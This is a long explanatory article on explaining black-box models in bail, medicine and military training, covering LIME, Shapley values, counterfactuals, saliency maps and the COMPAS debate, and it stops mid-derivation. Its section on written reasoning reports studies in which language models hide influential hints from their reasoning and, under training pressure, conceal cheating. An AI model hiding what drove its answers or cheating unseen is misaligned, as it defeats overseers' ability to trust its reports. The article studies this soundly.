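# Black-box machine learning in criminal justice, medicine and battlefield simulation, and the explanations each needs

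## What a black box is and who wants it explained

A black box is a machine learning model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Judges consult risk scores from such models when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Hospitals run models that flag high-risk patients, and armed forces train officers against computer-controlled opponents. People in all three settings have reason to ask why a model produced a particular output, and the research field that tries to answer them is called explainable AI, or XAI.

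### From features to a decision

A trained model is a formula or program that a computer has fitted to past cases. ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour, is typical. Its developers fitted it to data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A doctor enters a new patient's features (single items of input, such as her age), and the model returns a score, which is the estimated probability that her tumour is malignant. The doctor compares the score with a threshold, often 10%. A patient whose score is at or above the threshold has advanced surgery, and one whose score is below it has a more conservative operation.

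The 10% threshold does not come from the data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a surgeon who acts at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that a patient with cancer needed. The surgeon therefore treats the benefit of the needed operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each needed one) to 40% (three for every two). Two hospitals can therefore use the same model and choose different operations for the same woman. An account of how the model reached its score would not explain that difference, because people chose the threshold.

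### Complexity and secrecy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, one that is proprietary, or both.

A model can be too complex for even its owner to understand. Anthropic can inspect every number inside the large language models it builds, yet the introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, states that nobody really knows how such models work internally. Secrecy is a legal and commercial obstacle, and a secret model may be simple. Rudin reads the documentation of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, as describing a model that people could understand if its owner published it.

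Rudin points out that an outsider who wants to check a score from a complicated but public model at least knows which features the model uses and what form it takes, and can analyse it part by part. If the model is secret, the outsider may be unable to run it at all, however simple it is. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, add that the makers of secret models can describe them incompletely or misleadingly, and that errors then easily go unnoticed.

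Disclosing an algorithm ends its secrecy but does little to make a complex one understandable. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which summarises its ruling in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims a trade secret must hand the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much of it the customer may see. The judges also held that merely communicating an algorithm does not count as an explanation, since the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. They suggested that the company could say how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation,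 which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

In practice, the two problems reinforce each other. A company that sells a very simple model risks having someone work it out from its outputs, so, as Rudin notes, it has a reason to make the model complicated. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, identifies technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. Even when a formula is short and published, a defendant who cannot read it needs an expert to explain it.

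### Measuring accuracy

Explanations aside, anyone who relies on a model needs to know how good its scores are, and "good" has several meanings. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people one of three scores for some outcome, such as rearrest or a heart attack.

| Score | People | Had the outcome | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
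| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. Here they match exactly in every row. For example, nine of the 30 people scored at 30% had the outcome.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 30 people who had the outcome and 70 who did not, there are 2,100 pairs with one person from each group. The model ranks the person who had the outcome higher in 1,461 of them and gives both the same score in 478. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 1,700 divided by 2,100, or 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 when researchers tested it on 894 women recruited after its development.

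The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, and it depends on the threshold. If a court or clinic flags everyone scored at 50% or more, it wrongly flags 4 of the 70 people without the outcome, about 6%. With a threshold of 20%, it wrongly flags 25 of the 70, about 36%, but misses only 5 people who have the outcome, compared with 14 at the higher threshold. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is 25 out of 50, or half, at the 20% threshold.

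A model can do very well on one measure and be useless on another. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Dividing the probabilities in the table by 100 would likewise leave the AUC at 0.81, but nobody would reach either threshold and all 30 cases would be missed. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want the AUC reported with a calibration plot and a measure that counts the harms of both kinds of error, and they reject the idea that any particular AUC makes a model useful.

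### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and work through directly. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list the forms that researchers generally accept as interpretable: decision trees, sets of rules and linear models, which add up weighted features. Each branching point in a decision tree tests one feature ("is the patient over 50?"), and the path from the top to an end point reads as an if-then rule. Size matters as much as form, because even a decision tree is hard to read if it has two hundred tests. Rudin, citing psychological work on how few items people can hold in mind at once, treats the number of parts in a model as a useful measure of interpretability for data in tables.

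A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Two popular methods, LIME and Shapley values, estimate how much each feature contributed to a given score.

Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation covers a model's logic for every possible input, while a local one covers a single output, such as why this woman's tumour scored 40%. An interpretable model such as a decision tree provides both, because a reader can study the whole tree or trace one path through it. For a black box, a local explanation is usually easier to get, because behaviour that is complex overall may be fairly regular for inputs close to a given case. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) take this regularity as a working assumption in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* and propose building global explanations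 from many local ones.

An explanation is of little use unless it is faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the model's output. Researchers often report a weaker measure, which is how often a simple model built to imitate the black box gives the same outputs. In Rudin's example, a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, but not race. Both features correlate with race in the American data she has worked with, so the simple model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". That rule would still be false, because the black box doesn't use race. A lawyer who believed it would challenge the wrong thing and might miss a mistake in the client's criminal record.

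Rudin concludes from such cases that if a stand-in is right 90% of the time and nobody can tell which 10% is wrong, nobody can trust the explanation or the model behind it. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept that approximations leave things out but argue that how much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Rough rules may be enough to anticipate what a system will do next, while diagnosing a precise fault may require the causal chain. This defence works better for an engineer, who can test a doubtful explanation with another experiment, than for a defendant, who has only one hearing.

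### Who asks, and what for

A person affected by a decision wants to contest it, which requires a local explanation detailed enough to show a wrong entry or an irrelevant feature. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, puts organisations such as trade unions and consumer groups in the same category because they can bring complaints on behalf of many people. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI expertise need to know about algorithmic decisions, current explanations rarely meet their recipients' needs.

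Judges, doctors and commanders have to decide whether to rely on a black box's output, and the explanation they need depends on the situation. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when starting to use it, and the reasons behind one score when treating a patient. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, already offered explanations. When it asked for information, a doctor could type WHY and it would display in English the rule it was using, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Its makers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that they thought physicians would need this before accepting the program's advice. When they later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement.

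Developers want explanations that help them find a model's faults. Pedreschi and colleagues mention an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, an error that high accuracy can hide. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) interviewed organisations that use explanation methods and found that local explanations overwhelmingly went to engineers and data scientists checking a model before release. Few reached the people who used the output or were affected by the decision. Methods developed in this way may be poorly suited to a courtroom or a hospital ward.

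Auditors and regulators check the system as a whole. They care less about one person's score than about whether the model breaks the law or fails more often for some groups than for others, so they need global explanations, error rates and records. One document is unlikely to serve both them and end users, since *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal documentation auditors and regulators demand can conflict with the simplicity end users want.

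Some questions people ask about a model have nothing to do with its inner workings. For example, a judge can find a score's false positive rate useful without knowing how the model produces the score. Liao and Varshney report that interviews with 20 designers yielded more than 50 questions that users ask about AI products. Many were about why the system gave a particular prediction or how to get a different one. Others were about how often the system is right, what data it learned from and what users can do with its output.

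### Three settings

Criminal justice has used statistics to predict reoffending for almost a hundred years. Judges now see risk scores when they decide on pretrial release, sentencing and probation, and *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) notes that some of the most widely used scores come from secret, company-owned models. The accused person could lose their liberty and is often the only one in court who would recognise a wrong entry in the data. An explanation has to tell them which facts about them produced the score and whether those facts are correct.

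In medicine, 71% of American hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic health records in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, and most of those hospitals got the models from their records software supplier. The doctor who reads a model's score usually had no part in building the model, but can examine the patient and may know things the record leaves out. To decide when to overrule the score, the doctor needs to find out whether it reflects this patient's illness or something a clinician should discount.

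Armed forces use simulated soldiers to train officers, as in Full Spectrum Command, a game made for the US Army, and they use war games to try out plans. Unlike predictions in criminal justice and medicine, a simulated battle usually has no real counterpart that could show whether the model was right, so AUC and calibration give little help. Trainees learn from the after-action review, in which the military replays an exercise to find out what happened and why. If an attack fails, the officer has to know whether the plan was bad or whether the simulated enemy did something no real enemy would do.

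## How explanations are computed and where they mislead

LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and saliency maps all explain a black box by changing its input, or by measuring how sensitive its output is to such changes. Language models provide a fifth kind of explanation, the reasoning they write before an answer. A toy bail model can illustrate several of these. It predicts the risk of rearrest from two features, whether a defendant is young and whether they have prior arrests.

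| Defendant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Older, no prior arrests | 0.30 |
| Young, no prior arrests | 0.45 |
| Older, prior arrests | 0.50 |
| Young, prior arrests | 0.80 |

A young defendant with prior arrests scores 0.80 and asks why. This model is so small that the table explains it completely. With 30 yes-or-no features, the table would need more than a billion rows, so a post-hoc method has to condense the model's behaviour into a few numbers, a sentence or a picture, which loses some information.

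### LIME

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour around a single case. For a classifier that sorts documents, the steps are:

1. List the words in the document, each of which can be present or absent.
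2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few words to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

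$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

$f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models, $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ lists which parts are present and absent in $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ sums the weighted squared differences between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. LIME chooses the surrogate with the lowest $\mathcal{L} + \Omega$.

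The weights strongly affect the explanation, even when the black box and the formula stay the same. In the bail example, if all four kinds of defendant count equally, the best linear fit gives youth a coefficient of 0.225 and prior arrests 0.275. If the weights fall so steeply that the least similar defendant (older, no arrests) hardly counts, the coefficients become 0.30 and 0.35. The equal-weight surrogate also predicts a score of 0.76 for our defendant, although the model's actual score is 0.80.

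LIME has proved good at exposing crude faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". On websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. The researchers also deliberately trained the wolf-and-husky classifier badly, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted this classifier after seeing ten of its predictions. After they also saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

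To measure faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on interpretable models that used at most ten features per case, so they knew which features it should find. It found more than 90% of them. That is encouraging, but these models could be understood without LIME. If a black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will be faithful. Image patches are also sometimes inadequate as explanations. For example, they cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia photos "retro", because the sepia covers the whole photo. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user that figure alongside the explanation.

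### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this case and a baseline output. Feature $i$ receives

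$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ take this person's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over every order in which one could add the features.

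Take an older defendant with no arrests as the baseline. There are only two orders.

| Order | Youth adds | Prior arrests add |
|---|---|---|
| Youth first | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 |
| Prior arrests first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The two averages, 0.225 and 0.275, sum to 0.50, which is the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. But they don't show that the model raises the score further when a defendant is both young and has prior arrests, which a defence lawyer might want to know. Youth alone adds 0.15 and prior arrests alone add 0.20, for a total of 0.35. The other 0.15 appears only when a defendant has both features, and the formula assigns half of it to each.

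Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature's contribution must be zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds more to the output. LIME's usual weights can break the first and third conditions. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and they call this method Kernel SHAP.

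The proof applies only once someone has chosen the baseline, so it doesn't establish Shapley values as the one correct explanation. The defendant's score is 0.80 in every row below.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Credit to youth | Credit to prior arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no prior arrests | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Young, no prior arrests | 0.450 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Older, prior arrests | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0 |
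| Average defendant in this court | 0.484 | 0.048 | 0.268 |

For the last row, suppose that 80% of the court's defendants are young, that 20% have prior arrests and that the two features are unrelated. Where a feature is still unknown, the method averages the model's output over those defendants. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with this kind of average. Youth gets little credit here because most defendants in this court are young. Each row correctly explains why this score is higher than another, but the comparison score differs from row to row. A company that wanted to play down the role of age could therefore pick the second row without stating anything false.

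Exact calculation takes too long when there are many features, so software approximates it by sampling. The software also commonly assumes that features are independent. When it makes this assumption about related features, such as age and number of arrests, it may run the model on an 18-year-old with twenty arrests, a combination that hardly appears in the training data. According to *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), SHAP can give misleading attributions for this reason.

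Shapley values also don't show what causes an outcome. The calculation used only the model's outputs and a baseline, so it would give the same 0.275 whether being arrested made people more likely to offend again or police patrolled some streets more heavily and kept arresting the same residents. Likewise, a doctor who reads that a medicine raised a patient's risk score can't conclude that stopping the medicine would help, since sicker patients may be more likely to take it.

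### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The bank need not disclose its formula. To find such a statement, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered case $x'$:

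$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output $y'$, and the second penalises moving away from the real case $x$. The search starts from random values, adjusts them to lower the total, and raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Searches from other starting points may find different counterfactuals. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ normally varies between people. It keeps a £1,000 change in income from counting as a thousand times bigger than a one-year change in age. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions that leave most features unchanged, which are easier to put into a sentence.

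Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder distance, the search produced impossible people, including one with a grade average of −1.6 and others whose race was a fraction. With the distance above, and with race fixed at one of its two permitted values, the results made sense. One Black student would have had an average predicted grade if he or she had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white, which shows that the prediction for that student depended on race.

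The counterfactuals for the white students mentioned only the exam score, even though they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A company could therefore give every white applicant and many Black ones a true explanation that omits the model's use of race.

Suppose the court in the bail example detains anyone who scores 0.60 or more. Two counterfactuals then apply to our defendant, who would have scored 0.45 with no prior arrests and 0.50 at an older age. The first is useful if the arrests belong to someone else with the same name. The second gives the defendant nothing to correct, but it might help a lawyer argue that the court should not detain people for being young. A search that returns only the "closest" change would give one of the two, depending on how its designer measured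 distance.

Counterfactuals can also mislead about causes. In Wachter and colleagues' second example, a network predicted diabetes risk, and a search found the insulin level at which one woman's score would be about 0.5. The search changed only her insulin, but a real treatment might also change her weight or something else. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification for people checking their data for errors, since one wrong entry doesn't alter the others, but they accept that a doctor choosing a treatment may need a causal model.

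### Saliency maps

With images, "feature 40,212" means nothing to a doctor, so explanation methods colour in the picture instead. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, where $S$ is the network's score for a class such as "tumour". For each pixel, it measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Several methods refine this:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
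- GradCAM takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which yields a coarse map of regions.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which yields crisp outlines.
- Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's real and baseline values.

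Crisp outlines make a saliency map look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, until no learned weights remained. After each step, they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real relation between picture and label to learn. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

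Gradient maps and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM barely changed, so their maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The numbers in its maps changed sign almost at once, but the shape of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised, so anyone judging by eye would have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

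A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task and the images. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a randomised network. Whether the method is reliable is therefore less settled than the 2018 results suggest. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, since for most images nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

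Even a faithful map can show that a region mattered without showing how the network interpreted it. *Explainable AI* (Gohel, Singh and Mohanty, 2021) reproduces an image for which the maps for "dog" and "musical instrument" look essentially the same. A radiologist who sees a highlighted shadow on a lung still doesn't know whether the network treated it as a tumour or a scar.

### When explanations disagree

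Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants from the COMPAS data. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked several defendants' features in roughly opposite orders. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations of this network's predictions, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

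Some of this conflict is to be expected because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, a gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Two methods contradict each other only if they explain the same output with the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing features. In the bail table, changing the baseline moves all the credit from one feature to the other. Two experts in a courtroom could therefore settle part of their disagreement by agreeing on a baseline.

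LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so running either method twice on the same case may give different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this spread between runs and found that LIME's was 2.5 to 4.6 times SHAP's.

Disagreement between models is the hardest kind to resolve. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets, selected the cases where all five predicted the same outcome, and compared their SHAP explanations. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The average correlation was 0.68 between models built from decision trees, but only 0.42 between those models and logistic regression, a linear model. On the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both kinds of model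 rated high-risk, the most influential feature was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

SHAP may have been perfectly faithful to each of these models. They reached the same prediction by different routes, so their explanations differed. This is awkward for courts, because a defendant who hears "mainly your age" has learned about the model a vendor happened to choose, and an equally defensible model would have produced a different reason. Thackshanaramana suggests training several models and reporting an explanation only where they broadly agree. When agreement among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation matched 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when agreement was below 0.5.

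### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a colleague's explanation, and it may influence the answer, because the model generates the answer with the reasoning already in its input. But the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

To test whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong answer. When the answer switches to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists typical hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C, or a fragment of grading code that gives the answer away. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*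 (2026), the questions were real posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and the hint was that an expert thought they had not. That experiment drew only one response per version of each question, so some of the switches may have been chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

The largest recent count, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an openly downloadable reasoning model.

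| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the final answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning omitted the hint in about 12% of cases, and the final answer omitted it in about 67%. A doctor or planner who sees only the final answer would usually not know that the hint had influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that every model family it tested was less likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, than hints that involved breaking rules.

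Even the 12% is probably too high, because a hint counted as acknowledged if the text contained keywords that referred to it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) objects that a model can mention what the user prefers, then argue for that option as though on its merits. Its stricter measure counts only reasoning that records a decision to go along with the cue. Across the study's 15 models, such admissions were more common when the cue came in the user's message than when it came in material returned by a software tool, and more common for explicit cues than for implied ones. This is a problem for hospitals and military staffs, where a misleading cue could easily be in a retrieved document that the user never reads.

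Training can make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. According to the report, the penalty raised the share of cheating that the model did not mention from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### What each audience can learn

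For a person who wants to contest a score, a counterfactual is usually the most practical explanation, because it gives a fact and the value that would have changed the result. A list of Shapley values can also reveal an entry that the person recognises as false. Once they have found the error, the best evidence is the model's result on the corrected record, which involves no approximation. None of these methods shows whether the score was accurate or whether a feature deserved any weight.

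A judge or doctor can compare a list of LIME or SHAP contributions with what they know about the defendant or patient. A doctor who knows that a patient's high score rests on a faulty test result has good reason to overrule the score. Highlighted pixels in the corner of a scan suggest a fault, but a saliency map that highlights the right organ doesn't show how the network interpreted those pixels. A commander can search a language model's written reasoning for a false assumption about the enemy's strength, but failing to find one isn't a sign that the advice is sound.

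Developers are in the best position to catch misleading explanations. They can try several baselines, repeat LIME until the results settle, randomise a network's weights, or plant a hint and see what happens. If an explanation misleads them, they lose an afternoon's work, and a crude fault, such as a classifier identifying wolves by the snow behind them, usually shows up after a few examples.

Explanations of single cases help auditors and regulators least. Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis instead for uncovering systematic bias. Auditors can still require whoever supplies an explanation to record how they produced it, including the baseline, distance measure, number of samples and model version, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

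## Risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole

People booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, usually answer a questionnaire. Software called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) uses their answers and criminal records to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Journalists obtained thousands of these scores under Florida's open-records laws, so much of the public argument about COMPAS concerns this one county.

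### How COMPAS produces a score

COMPAS works in four steps:

1. Staff collect 137 items of information. Some come from criminal records, some from the defendant, and some are an official's own judgement.
2. The software combines related answers into subscales, such as history of violence or substance abuse.
3. It multiplies each subscale, and the defendant's age, by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score.
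4. It converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners prints the sum for violent reoffending, which *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* reproduces. In symbols, it is

$$\text{raw score}=-w_1 A-w_2 F+w_3 V+w_4 E+w_5 N$$

where $A$ is age, $F$ is age at first arrest, and $V$, $E$ and $N$ are the subscales for history of violence, work and education, and history of noncompliance (breaking the terms of probation, for example). The guide gives no values for the weights. It lists the questions behind each subscale but not how the software combines them.

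Northpointe and its critics disagree about how many of the 137 items affect a defendant's scores. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the other items concern a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, count up to 26 items behind the violence score. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one input can be a subscale based on a dozen answers. Either way, a defendant asked whether his mother was ever arrested can't tell whether the answer will affect his score.

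A COMPAS score ranks a person against the local comparison group, so someone giving the same answers could get a 7 in one county and a 5 in another. A score of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of rearrest. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

In Broward County, the scores mainly inform pretrial release decisions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports that judges in nine states were receiving scores from COMPAS or similar tools at sentencing by 2016. Since the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis*, a sentencing report in that state that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that Northpointe, the tool's developer, keeps the weighting secret. Northpointe objects that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that this access does not extend to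 the person being scored.

### The Rodríguez case

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him over an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that a New York parole board denied him parole in July 2016, after ten years without a disciplinary infraction. One of the board's main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", which is on a separate scale from the recidivism score.

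The mistake was in question 19, where the evaluator judges whether the prisoner seems to have a significant discipline problem. Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. The prisoner's official disciplinary record is a separate input, so question 19 adds the evaluator's opinion to the facts.

Rodríguez could not look up how much question 19 counted, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on that question. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez had assembled a counterfactual explanation by hand, but it came from another man's form. Only a new calculation on his own corrected form could have shown what his score should have been.

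He never got one. The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the board should not see the old score. But nobody ran the software again, a formal complaint failed, and in January 2017 he faced the board with the same score. He won parole this time and left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

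The secret weights, which that article blames for Rodríguez's failure to get the error corrected, were only part of the problem. The prison accepted that the answer was wrong and could have rescored him without knowing the weights. But with published weights, Rodríguez could have calculated the right score himself and taken it to the board.

### What ProPublica found, and the reply

In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, tested whether COMPAS treated black and white defendants alike. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They could follow 7,214 of these for two years. They counted a new arrest in that time as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some minor violations, and treated any score of 5 or more as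 flagging a risk of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 | 7,214 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% | 45% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% | 37% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% | 61% |

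Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against black people. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black defendants who were arrested again to have had a low score.

Northpointe based its reply on the last row of the table, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. About six in ten flagged people in both racial groups had a new arrest, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for each group. Flores and colleagues made a similar defence in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, where they checked calibration at each score and found no racial bias.

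Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the same data and confirmed both sets of figures. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races, but its error rates were unequal at every threshold she examined. It ranked defendants about equally well within each race. ProPublica's concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for time, was about 0.62 for both.

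### Why both can be true

Chouldechova showed that four quantities constrain one another in any group: the base rate $p$ (the share who reoffend), the PPV, the false positive rate (FPR), and the true positive rate (TPR, the share of reoffenders whom the score flags).

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend and the score correctly flags $\text{TPR}\times pN$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

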